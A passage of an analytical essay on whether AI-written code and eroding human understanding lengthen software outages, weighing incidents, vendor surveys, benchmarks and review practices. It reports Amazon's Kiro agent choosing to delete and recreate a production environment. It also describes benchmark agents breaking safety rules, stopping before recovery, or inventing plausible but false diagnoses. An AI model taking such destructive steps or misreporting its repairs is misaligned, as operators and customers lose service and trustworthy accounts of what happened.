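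That outage reached well beyond offices. Associated Press' *Microsoft outage shows the risks of relying on a single technology provider* (2026) reports that it disrupted police emergency calls and court operations, among other things. Elkhodr (2026), in *Microsoft has suffered a global outage*, mentions family violence workers who reportedly could not open their client databases. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) notes that some protections against malicious email were also slower than usual. But most people could still use Teams, telephones worked, and Microsoft eventually delivered all the business email it had queued. Redmond (2026) writes in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that his own email came back after nearly 18 hours. A widely repeated figure of 74 affected countries came from user reports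 to the website Downdetector, as Heer points out, so the outage's true extent is uncertain.

Opinions differ on how much worse things could get. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the Microsoft outage one of the biggest ever and possibly worse than CrowdStrike's, in remarks quoted by Tsai. Hale (2026) reports in *You do increase the risk of something going wrong* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thinks people should prepare for mass outages to become normal. Elkhodr thinks the whole internet is unlikely to go down, because it has no single part on which everything depends, but expects services that rely on the same systems to keep failing together.

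The absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak reassurance. Even if the chance of one were 10% every year, six years would pass without one more than half the time. The record does show that a catastrophe would require something that has not happened yet, most likely a failure as broad as CrowdStrike's or Microsoft's that engineers could not diagnose for weeks. Shared software can make a failure that broad, and the loss of human understanding would matter mainly by making it last longer.

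### Where this leaves premise 5

Premise 5 is the best supported premise so far, at least for inherited flaws and cascading failures, both of which have happened on a very large scale. Its claim that a fault in shared software reaches every service that uses it is too strong, because versions and configurations differ, barriers sometimes stop a fault from spreading, and many users of a flawed library never meet the conditions that trigger the flaw.

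The premise also fits the rest of the argument less well than it seems to, because sharing spreads fixes as well as faults and lets a few people who understand a component repair it for everyone. Sharing is most dangerous when those few people are missing, which is why premise 4 matters so much here. If agents replace shared libraries with private code, fewer flaws will spread through shared code, but each one will be harder to find and will need its own repair. The least certain part is whether the private versions would also fail together, because nobody has measured how often separate agents put the same fault into running systems.

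## Have outages been traced to AI-written code?

Large outages happened long before AI wrote much code, so recent ones support the worry only if AI-written code and missing understanding contributed to them. To trace an outage to the problem that the six premises describe, an investigator has to establish three things:

1. AI wrote the change.
2. The change caused the failure.
3. Missing understanding let the change through or slowed the repair.

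If an agent had written the bank's retry code, the first condition would hold, and the second would hold in part, because the retry caused the outage only in combination with the new version of the library. The third would depend on how well people understood the code. If the reviewer had approved it unread, and the engineer on call had spent six hours looking for someone who could explain it, the outage would be a clear case of the feared harm. If the reviewer had studied the code and helped find the fault within half an hour, it would have made no difference that an agent wrote it.

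Even an outage that met all three conditions would not show that AI makes outages more common. If agents write 60% of a company's changes, and their changes are as risky as people's, agents will have written about 30 of the changes behind its next 50 outages. Reports that AI-written code caused those 30 outages could be accurate, but AI would have increased the total only if it had also led the company to make more changes.

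### Two sets of incidents at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), what they are spending, stopped working in one region of mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that four people told the Financial Times the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

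Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

The two accounts mostly agree on what happened but disagree on what to call it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But permissions only limit what can go wrong, and the agent chose the deletion.

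The incident meets the first condition only loosely, because Kiro acted on a running system instead of writing code that somebody merged. There is little evidence for the third condition, because a colleague might have understood the system but had no chance to object. AWS would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use.

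One senior AWS employee told the newspaper about two such outages, in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the second outage did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). On 5 March, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. Reports on Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment".

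The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a weekly meeting of Amazon's retail engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors, but did not specify the incidents. According to Roytburg, the newspaper later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

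Amazon replied that the meeting had covered a few unrelated outages from a single week, of which only one involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the one involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The note described a trend over months and Amazon's reply covers one week, so the reply contradicts the note less directly than it seems to.

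According to other internal documents, which Business Insider reported and NDTV described, Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March that its AI assistant Q partly triggered. It lost 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March, which the documents attribute to a change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon therefore lost about 2% as many orders in the incident with a reported link to AI as in the one without.

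### The outdated wiki

If Amazon's account is right, the wiki incident doesn't meet the first condition, but it is still the closest of these cases to the worry about lost understanding. The engineer acted on a false belief about how a system worked. The documentation was out of date, and nobody who knew better corrected the advice in time.

An engineer could have made the same mistake by reading the wiki without any AI. But someone who opens an old page may notice that it is three years old or mentions a tool the team no longer uses, and someone who asks a colleague may hear that the page is wrong. An AI tool that turns the page into a direct answer can remove those warnings. Amazon has not published what the tool displayed or what the engineer already knew, so it is unclear whether that happened here.

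The case suggests that the three conditions are slightly too narrow. People can lose their understanding of a system when AI answers their questions about it, even if people wrote all the code.

Job cuts could instead explain at least some of Amazon's outages. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes. Departing staff take their understanding of the code with them, whether people or AI wrote it, so a rise in outages after both layoffs and a push to use AI can't be attributed to either without more detail.

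### The outages of November 2026

Seven well-known organisations had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026, which led to much speculation about AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects what each organisation had disclosed.

| Date | Organisation | What people lost | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools | A latent defect in an update from the summer |
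| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All US departures for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Punctual departures | An outage of its own system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Prompt transfers | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | Apple Music, the App Store and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
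| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Routine maintenance |

The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected or caused by attackers, and the companies said they had no evidence of either. Microsoft added that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". That probably rules out an agent acting on the servers, but it is less clear whether it rules out a model having helped write the July update. The reported causes do not show who or what wrote the software that failed at the other organisations, so the first condition is unresolved for most of the list.

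Whether seven outages in a week are more than chance depends on how often such outages normally happen. If large organisations have an average of two newsworthy outages a week, independently of one another, a calendar week with at least seven will occur in about one year in five. With an average of three, such a week will occur in most years, and with an average of one, about once in 230 years. The average is hard to estimate because it depends on news coverage. After Microsoft's outage, for example, reporters had more reason to write about people who couldn't sign in to Marriott's app.

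AI played an indirect part in at least one of the outages. In October, security researchers used AI to find serious flaws in PHP, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. On the day of the NSA's outage, US authorities were also urging organisations to patch a flaw in Java that a start-up had found with the help of AI.

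Here AI found faults in old code and people's repairs caused the disruption, which is almost the reverse of the usual story. Such repairs can still expose gaps in staff's understanding of a system. For example, an administrator might type a setting into a running program and never save it. The program works for two years, then a patch requires a restart and the setting is lost. If that administrator has left, the remaining staff have to work out what the program needs. By finding more flaws, AI makes people change old systems more often and sooner than they had planned, including systems that nobody has understood for years.

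### What the surveys can show

Surveys of engineers and their managers seem to give a much clearer answer, since large majorities report incidents that they associate with AI. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers one sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) reports on a poll by Lightrun, which also sells debugging tools. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* and New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) come from companies that sell code review and monitoring.

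| Sponsor | Respondents | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July–August 2026 | 81% had an incident or outage linked to the use of AI coding tools within six months |
| CodeRabbit | 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, published November 2026 | 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones |
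| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, March 2026 | 89% had at least one AI-related incident; a quarter had a complete outage directly caused by AI-generated code |
| New Relic | Technology leaders, 2026 | 78% reported more incidents |
| Lightrun | 200 reliability and operations leaders in the US, UK and EU, published April 2026 | 43% of AI-generated code needed manual debugging in production |

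All five sponsors benefit if managers worry about AI-written code. A larger problem is that the incident figures count companies with at least one incident involving AI-written code. Suppose a company has 30 incidents in six months, most of them minor, and each has a 5% chance of involving AI-written code. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, close to Undo's 81%. Agents at that company might be writing half the code and causing far fewer incidents than people do. All of the companies probably also had an incident involving human-written code.

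The wording weakens the figures further, because an incident "linked to" AI tools could include the one where the engineer followed the outdated wiki. Qodo's question about complete outages directly caused by AI-generated code is much stricter, and its figure of one in four is the most worrying in the table. But respondents judged the cause themselves, and a complete outage could mean anything from losing an internal tool to stopping payments.

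New Relic's results fit the earlier finding that volume may be a bigger problem than quality. Most respondents rated AI-generated code above human-written code at review, yet 78% reported more incidents once it was running. Nearly two thirds also said their teams ship AI-generated code without checking it line by line, so some faults may have escaped review.

Undo's survey comes closest to the third condition. Its respondents estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it, and that engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. Stokel-Walker attributes the long debugging hours largely to that unread or half-read code, but the survey can't establish this. The field studies that Wyrich reviewed found that developers already spent most of their time understanding code well before agents existed. The 35% is also managers'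 estimate of what other people understand, which few managers could check.

### Bainbridge's ironies

AI could weaken people's ability to deal with outages, whatever the cause, so the first sign of trouble may not be an outage caused by an agent's change. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, set out the reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

She argued that designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the parts they know how to specify. The operator must do the rest, including taking over when the automation cannot handle a situation. This requires more skill than routine work because something unusual has gone wrong. Yet skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant responds mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, practice that automation takes away. Automation can also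 hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, much as the bank's retries hid brief network failures.

The people who supervise a newly automated plant usually ran it by hand before. Bainbridge warned that automated systems may be "riding on their skills", which later operators will not have. She also noted the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

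Her argument applies closely to engineers on call. Suppose six engineers share 120 incidents a year, and one in ten is hard. Each handles two hard incidents and eighteen easy ones. If an agent takes over all the easy ones, each engineer still handles two hard incidents, but without the eighteen easy ones from which they used to learn where the logs are, which services depend on which, and how the system behaves on a normal Monday.

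Reliability engineers have noticed the parallel. J. Paul Reed, who manages incidents at the financial company Chime, gave a talk in March 2026 called *The Ironies of AI²*. Uptime Labs, which trains incident responders, applies the same reasoning under the name "Leftover Principle" (InfoQ, 2026). Responders who join an incident only after an AI has tried to fix it may have to catch up on what has happened. Great Circle (2026) adds that an engineer who worked on a service last week would notice something odd about it today, while one who left the work to a tool would not. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache sees a similar problem with calling in the author of broken code, since that person may only have prompted an AI.

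Engineers at PagerDuty, which sells software that alerts people to incidents, expect AI code review to be "better on average and worse in the tail". They also expect that responders will no longer get the easy incidents that taught them the job.

These are arguments and predictions from practitioners, some of whose employers sell related products. None is based on measurements of whether engineers who hand incidents to AI get worse at handling the remaining ones. It is plausible that they do, because people forget skills they don't use. How much harm this does is less certain. If agents also made hard incidents rarer, say one a year per engineer instead of two, customers could be better off even if each one took somewhat longer to resolve.

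Bainbridge's point about former manual operators also makes the present record hard to interpret. Most senior engineers on call today learned their systems before agents could do the work, so little harm should have appeared yet even if she is right. But that reasoning could be used indefinitely to explain away a lack of evidence. A fairer test would compare engineers with the same number of years in the job. If those who trained alongside agents do not take longer to resolve hard incidents than their predecessors did, the argument is wrong about software.

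### Repair times

There is hardly any public data on whether outages take longer to repair when AI wrote the code. The closest is Lightrun's poll, in which 88% of companies needed two or three manual redeployments to confirm that an AI-generated fix worked in production. The poll result covers AI-generated fixes regardless of who wrote the faulty code, and without a figure for human fixes, it is unclear whether two or three redeployments is unusual. In Undo's survey, 93% of respondents said that an AI hallucination had led to the wrong diagnosis of a fault, which could lengthen a repair, but again a single occurrence was enough to count.

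Many companies track their average time to resolve an incident, but that average can improve while serious outages get longer. Suppose a company has 90 routine incidents a year that take an hour each and 10 hard ones that take 10 hours each. The average is 1.9 hours. Agents then settle the routine ones in 12 minutes, but the engineers are out of practice and need 15 hours for each hard one. The average falls to about 1.7 hours, although the hard incidents last 50% longer. If the company stops recording the incidents that agents settle on their own, the average jumps to 15 hours, which greatly exaggerates the decline and leaves out the faster routine fixes.

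Repair times for hard incidents therefore need to be analyzed separately, as do the stages of each repair. A lack of understanding should mainly lengthen the time it takes to find the cause and design a fix. In the Microsoft 365 outage, engineers took 15 hours to begin installing a fix, while much of the CrowdStrike outage was spent restarting computers whose fault was already understood.

### What incident reports would have to record

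A company could settle much of this from its incident reports if engineers recorded who or what wrote the faulty lines, whether a person had read them before they went live, and when the team found the cause, chose a fix and restored service. Engineers would also need to record at the start of the incident whether anyone on the team could explain the code, because by the end of an investigation several people can. For comparison, the company would need the same information about outages caused by human-written code, along with the number of changes made by agents and the number made by people.

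With invented numbers, the average time to find the cause might look like this:

| | Somebody could explain the code | Nobody could |
|---|---|---|
| People wrote it | 2 hours (80 outages) | 9 hours (20 outages) |
| An agent wrote it | 2 hours (40 outages) | 9 hours (60 outages) |

Overall, engineers would take 3.4 hours to find a fault in human-written code and 6.2 hours in an agent's code. Agents' code would be no harder to diagnose in itself, since the times for the two kinds of code are equal within each column. The whole difference would arise because agents' code more often has nobody who can explain it, as premise 2 predicts. If engineers instead took 6.2 hours to find a fault in agents' code in both columns, the code itself would be harder to diagnose, which is the stronger form of premise 3, and having people read it would not help.

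Amazon's briefing note suggests that some companies already sort incidents by whether AI assisted the change. Recording who understood the code is harder, partly because it can look like blaming a colleague. Very large outages are so rare that one company could wait years for enough of them to compare. Several companies would therefore have to publish their records in the same format.

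## Can AI, tests or proofs replace human understanding?

In the invented incident records, engineers took nine hours to find a fault when nobody could explain the code. If an agent could explain it in ten minutes, it would hardly matter that nobody had understood it before. Premise 6 is that agents, tests and mathematical proofs can't make up for missing human understanding. If that is false, the failures could be easy to repair even if the other five premises are true.

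### The case for replacement

A team needs to understand a system so that it can predict what a change will do, find faults and repair them. If an agent can do all this on request, the team can know much less and still do its work. Programmers already rely on compilers in this way. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees predicted that "AI will be the same thing", recalling that people distrusted early compilers and wanted to check the machine code, but that most of them eventually stopped writing it.

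An AI agent should be compared with whoever would otherwise be available, who may be one exhausted maintainer or an engineer who has never opened the file. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped researchers find critical flaws in PHP that its maintainers had missed. If the programmers of an old banking system have all retired, an agent could translate it into a newer language and run both versions on past transactions to see where the results differ.

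The evidence is strongest for diagnosis. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, gave AI systems the records of 90 incidents and asked which component was at fault. The best run used Codex, a general coding agent, with the model GPT-6.1 Sol. Its first answer was right in 88.9% of cases, and each case took less than five minutes and cost about 26 cents. The best statistical method was right in 38.9% of cases, and random guessing in 5.5%.

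In one of these incidents, the error logs were misleading. An online shop's inventory service had stopped receiving requests, so it logged no errors, while the shopping cart logged hundreds because it could not connect to inventory. Some specialised tools with fixed procedures wrongly identified the cart as the cause. The general agents could choose what to read, so they followed the failed connections to inventory and found that its traffic had collapsed.

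Companies already use agents this way. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at Amazon early one Sunday morning. Within 14 minutes, an agent had ruled out the competing explanations and posted a diagnosis with its evidence. The engineer on call read it, made the decision and typed one sentence. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude why 44 tests had stopped running, a question that would once have taken an hour to answer. Claude traced the problem to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that such agents help smaller teams find the causes of incidents.

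Microsoft uses a similar system for its cloud databases. Much of the troubleshooting knowledge was scattered across documents and senior engineers' experience, so the system learned from more than 1,300 past incidents, according to Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues in *SuperDRI*. Engineers presumably worked through most of those incidents themselves. If agents handle the next 1,300, people will leave fewer such records to learn from. Bainbridge made a similar point, that automation can depend on skills people acquired before it.

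Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell AI products and chose which successes to describe. But the results of Bi and colleagues suggest that these cases are not flukes, at least for diagnosis.

### From diagnosis to repair

Bi and colleagues made diagnosis easier than it often is. They left out incidents that had several faults or whose records held no evidence of the cause, and an agent only had to name a component. At the bank, an agent could have correctly answered "the network library", but somebody would still have had to switch off one set of retries, clear the stalled payments and make sure no customer paid twice.

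In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the whole repair. They set up three business applications, including an online shop and a workplace chat system, and broke them in 20 ways. An agent had an hour to fix each fault. To pass, it had to restore the service under continuing traffic, make a repair that lasted (for example, through a restart), and leave protected data and unrelated settings alone. The best configuration, which used GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64% of its trials.

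The agents usually took their first correct step within a few minutes. They made every change in the reference solution in 55% of all trials, yet 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system recovered, often leaving behind a backlog or duplicate records from the fault. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, for instance by raising a limit too far after already fixing it. More reasoning made little difference. The models passed 39% of trials at the lowest reasoning setting and 44% at the highest.

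Fu and colleagues chose these tasks partly because they were hard for leading models, and no people attempted them, so the 64% doesn't show that agents are worse than engineers. Fu and colleagues cite one study with a human comparison, DBA-Bench, in which database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults in live databases and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. They also cite R2Act, which found that models chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

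Agents do much worse when many things break at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with an average of six active at any time. In the main runs, the best AI method found the cause of about half the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.3% of them before the faults ended. The test was very harsh, with each fault lasting only four to twelve minutes, and the researchers used cheaper models. Real outages seldom involve six unrelated faults, but in a cascading failure engineers also have to work out which of many alarms matter while the situation keeps changing.

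### Explanations that sound right

An agent can also explain the code or the fault to people who then make the repair, but they must notice when the explanation is wrong. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) found that models often invent plausible causes or present the symptoms as the cause. In one example, a model correctly identified that file uploads were failing but attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database". The actual cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic between servers.

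A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0, in which many correct diagnoses were not grounded in the evidence. A correct diagnosis with bad reasoning is still useful to an on-call engineer, but she can't use the reasoning to tell it from a wrong one.

Alex Palcuie, who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, describes a similar weakness in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026). Palcuie says Claude is superhuman at reading logs but still struggles to tell causes from correlations. According to daily.dev's summary of the talk, Claude once mistook a broken cache (a store of recently used data) for a lack of capacity. A team that accepted this diagnosis might have added servers and left the cache broken.

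People can check some explanations without understanding the code, because a good explanation leads to predictions they can test. Suppose an agent tells the bank that the library is sending each of the program's four attempts three times. If so, switching off the library's retries should cut the number of messages by two thirds. An engineer who has never seen either piece of code could try this on one server and count the messages. This is a serious objection to premise 6, since checking a diagnosis is often much easier than finding one. Such tests are less useful when they take hours or when a wrong guess could destroy data.

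The reason for a design is harder to check, because it may not be in the code. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said he sometimes has to ask a developer why something was written a certain way, but that "the model has no way to ask". An agent can still produce a reason, and a newcomer may have nothing to check it against.

### Handing the repair back to AI

Some developers don't ask for an explanation. Another interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that when people can't understand faulty code, they have AI find and fix the bug, then run regression tests, which check that whatever used to work still does. In the survey that followed, 53.9% of respondents rated this approach effective, the lowest share for any of the 12 practices they judged. Most respondents build coding agents or similar tools, so one might have expected them to rate it higher.

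They preferred a more radical idea, which 67.1% rated effective. A team would keep the specification, tests and surrounding infrastructure, and have an AI regenerate the code when needed. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software. Naur also preferred rewriting a dead program to reviving it, but he wanted the new programmers to build a theory of the program while writing it. If an agent rewrites the program, the team may understand the new code no better than the old.

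Regeneration is also riskier for infrastructure than for a small internal tool, because other systems come to depend on behaviour that nobody specified. Suppose the bank's program has always sent orders in the sequence customers placed them, and an accounting system relies on that. A regenerated program could meet every written requirement but send the orders in a different sequence, and the bank would learn that the sequence mattered only after it caused errors in the accounts.

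### How a prompt differs from a compiler's input

The comparison with compilers depends on what each tool receives. A programming language has a definition of what each instruction means, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. A prompt can leave out most of the decisions that the finished program contains. Here is the bank's retry again:

| Decision | Code that the developer gives a compiler | Prompt: "Resend payments that hang" |
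|---|---|---|
| First pause | five seconds | not stated |
| Later pauses | longer each time | not stated |
| Number of attempts | four | not stated |
| Identification number | the original one | not stated |

A programmer can ignore the machine instructions because all four decisions are in the source code. The prompt leaves those decisions to the agent, and the code may be the only complete record of them. If nobody reads that code, nobody at the bank knows what the agent decided. A detailed prompt would close much of this gap, but its writer would first have to find out about duplicate payments, and would learn much of what the developer learned by writing the code.

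Agents are also less repeatable. One interviewee in the same study could run an identical setup twice and get different scores. When a supplier updates a model, software built on it may also behave differently even though the customer changed nothing. Such variation matters less for ordinary code, which a team saves once an agent has written it, than for software that the team regenerates or counts on an agent to repair during an outage.

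Better models seem to narrow this second gap. Bi and colleagues ran agents three times on each incident. Agents using the cheaper GPT-6 Luna were right in some runs but not others for about a third of the incidents, compared with 7–8% for those using GPT-6.1 Sol.

The missing decisions are a different problem. A better model may infer that a bank doesn't want its customers to pay twice. But if the bank hasn't decided whether to keep trying a payment for an hour or tell the customer after a minute that it failed, the model can't work out which the bank would prefer. It can prompt someone to decide, and that person needs to understand payments and customers, but not necessarily the code. Programmers who stopped reading machine code also kept this kind of knowledge, which was the part Naur cared about most.

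### What tests leave out

Tests show how a program behaves in the cases that a person or an agent thought to try. If its behaviour depends on 20 conditions, each either on or off, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a suite of 2,000 tests covers at most 0.2% of them. Testers therefore choose cases carefully, and as few as eight tests can cover every combination of any two conditions. That would include the pair that caused the bank's outage, a slow network and a library that retries. But testers must first list both conditions, and nobody at the bank knew that the library had begun to retry.

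Faulty code often passes its tests. When Tian and colleagues introduced code faults through ordinary changes, every fault passed the unit tests of the service it broke. Fu and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which 7.8% of the patches were counted as correct even though they failed the developers' own tests. Tests can also reject good code. Lyu and colleagues heard that teams judge agents by certain tests simply because those tests exist, even when they are out of date.

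Agents can write far more tests than people have time for, including tests that simulate network failures. These should catch many faults, but when the same agent writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same mistake. For example, if the agent's code wrongly gives each attempt at a request a new identification number, its test will also require a new number. That test will pass on the faulty code and fail if a colleague later corrects it.

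### What a proof leaves out

A mathematical proof can cover every case at once. The bank could write down a rule such as

payments(*o*) ≤ 1 for every order *o*,

where payments(*o*) is the number of times the customer pays for that order. An agent could then write the retry together with a proof that it obeys the rule however long the network hangs. A small checking program could confirm the proof without anybody reading it.

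A program that never sends any orders also satisfies this rule, so the bank also needs a rule that every order eventually goes through if the network recovers. The proof also has to assume that the network recognises a repeated identification number. If the network starts deleting numbers after 24 hours, an order resent after that could charge the customer twice, even though the proof would still be valid. Neither rule limits how many messages the program sends, so the two sets of retries that overloaded the network could satisfy both rules.

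The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme case of certainty without understanding. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

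Mathematicians could rely on the result before they understood the proof because the hypothesis is short and they have long known what it means. Similarly, if an agent proves that a program meets its specification, software engineers need to understand only the specification and the proof's assumptions, which may be far shorter than the code.

But nobody has a short statement of everything that customers, regulators and other banks expect from a payments program, and those expectations change, whereas the Riemann hypothesis stays the same. Proofs are therefore most useful for parts with a stable purpose, such as encryption or the rule against double payment, and least useful for parts where people still disagree about what the program should do.

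### What people still have to do

Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. He adds that people make the same mistakes. A test or proof based on the same wrong idea can't prevent these mistakes, so someone has to know what the system is for.

Someone also has to be accountable for the system. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that an AI can't be accountable because it can't suffer consequences, and that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. He accepts unread code in personal tools and prototypes, where a failure does little harm, but not in finance, aviation or power plants.

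The second half of his argument is too strong. A bank's directors are already accountable for software that none of them could read, and an airline's managers for engines they couldn't repair. They rely on inspections, records and people they have reason to trust. So accountability requires someone who can judge whether the evidence is good enough. That may take less knowledge than writing the code, though for now it still takes a lot. In December 2026, Lamb knew of no valuable production system that agents had built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review.

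### When the AI is down too

An agent can repair a system only if the agent itself is running. Suppose the bank's payments program and the model behind its repair agent run on the same large cloud. A faulty update that disables the cloud's internal network would then stop both the payments and the agent.

The bank has a contract with a second AI company, whose model runs elsewhere. But the bank's staff sign in through a service on the failed cloud, so they can't give the second agent access to anything. Thousands of other customers have also turned to the second company, and its servers are slowing down.

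The bank can wait for the cloud company to fix its network. But suppose the cloud company's engineers also depend on an agent that runs on their own cloud, and none of them understands the network code well enough to fix it without the agent. The agent can't run until the network is fixed, so the outage lasts until somebody finds a way to restore one without the other.

Suppose a cloud is down 0.1% of the time, and the AI service meant to help with its outages is down 0.5% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.1% × 0.5% = 0.0005% of the time, or less than three minutes a year. If the AI service can't run without the cloud, both are down for nearly nine hours a year, because it is unavailable during every cloud outage.

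Parts of this loop already exist. Somarouthu's team runs the service that carries every request from Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to the models behind it. The team also uses Kiro to investigate its outages, so Kiro's own requests presumably pass through the service it is investigating. At Anthropic, Palcuie has the task of "having to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down", according to QCon London's *Speaker* page. Both companies still have engineers who can step in.

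A second AI provider is not a certain backup, because providers can fail at the same time. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) describes overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, though one of the Claude models kept working. None of the companies gave a clear cause. The services may have shared a faulty component, or users who left one may have overloaded the next. Many teams seem not to have planned for such outages. In an advertisement for an October discussion, *How do you respond when your AI tooling and models fail?*, the company incident.io said that most engineering teams depend on AI models but don't treat them like other dependencies.

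Engineers could break the loop without understanding all the code. They could keep a capable model on separate machines with their own power and network, along with copies of the code and a way to sign in that doesn't use the cloud. They would have to practise with it, because an untested backup may fail too. They would also need a few people who can get the basic services running by hand if the backup fails. A bank could perhaps rely on others for this, but the companies that run the clouds and the models can't all rely on one another.

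### How far premise 6 holds

For today's systems, premise 6 is too strong about diagnosis but mostly right about repair. Agents can already find the cause of many isolated faults faster than a person could, and engineers can often check the answer without knowing the code. But an agent that fails at about a third of its repairs in a test environment cannot replace people who know a payments network, especially if it reports success while the damage remains. Tests and proofs reduce how much people need to understand, but only where someone has correctly described what the program should do.

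Further progress could change much of this, perhaps soon. Claude Opus 5 passed 36% of Fu and colleagues' trials, and its successor, Opus 5.5, passed 54%. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol was smaller, from 37% to 39%. If agents learn to confirm that a system has recovered and to leave a working repair alone, premise 6 could become false for most faults, including many in code that no person has read. A convincing test would check whether agents can end real outages in such code as reliably as experienced teams do in code they know, including the rare outages where going back to an earlier version fails.

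Even with better models, people would still need to decide what a system should do and judge whether it does it. The models also couldn't help while they are switched off, though separate backups could make that rare. People would then mostly need to understand what the system is for, how to assess the evidence that it works, and how to restart the basic services. This is far less than knowing the code, but a company could lose it in the same way if nobody practises it.

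## Practices meant to keep code understood

Programmers have proposed many ways to help people keep understanding a system. Some would change people's habits, while others would change the written records they keep or the tools they use. Few are supported by any data.

### Gates, small changes and rotation

A comprehension gate is a rule that nobody merges code they can't explain. Storey suggests that at least one person on a team should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues also wants the author to explain how the change can fail and why they chose that approach. A student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) set their own gate by rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it.

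One practice is to require programmers to explain each block of AI-generated code before they can add it. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* with 78 novice programmers, who had up to 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude freely, and the rest used Claude but had to explain its code. A second model, GPT-4o, graded the explanations. It rejected those that only said what the code did and accepted those that explained why, for example that the program waits for the database to confirm a course so that the page can't show something false. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass.

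Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and put a fault into each participant's program. The program no longer waited for the database, so a course could appear on screen and vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the fault.

| | No AI | AI without a gate | AI with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
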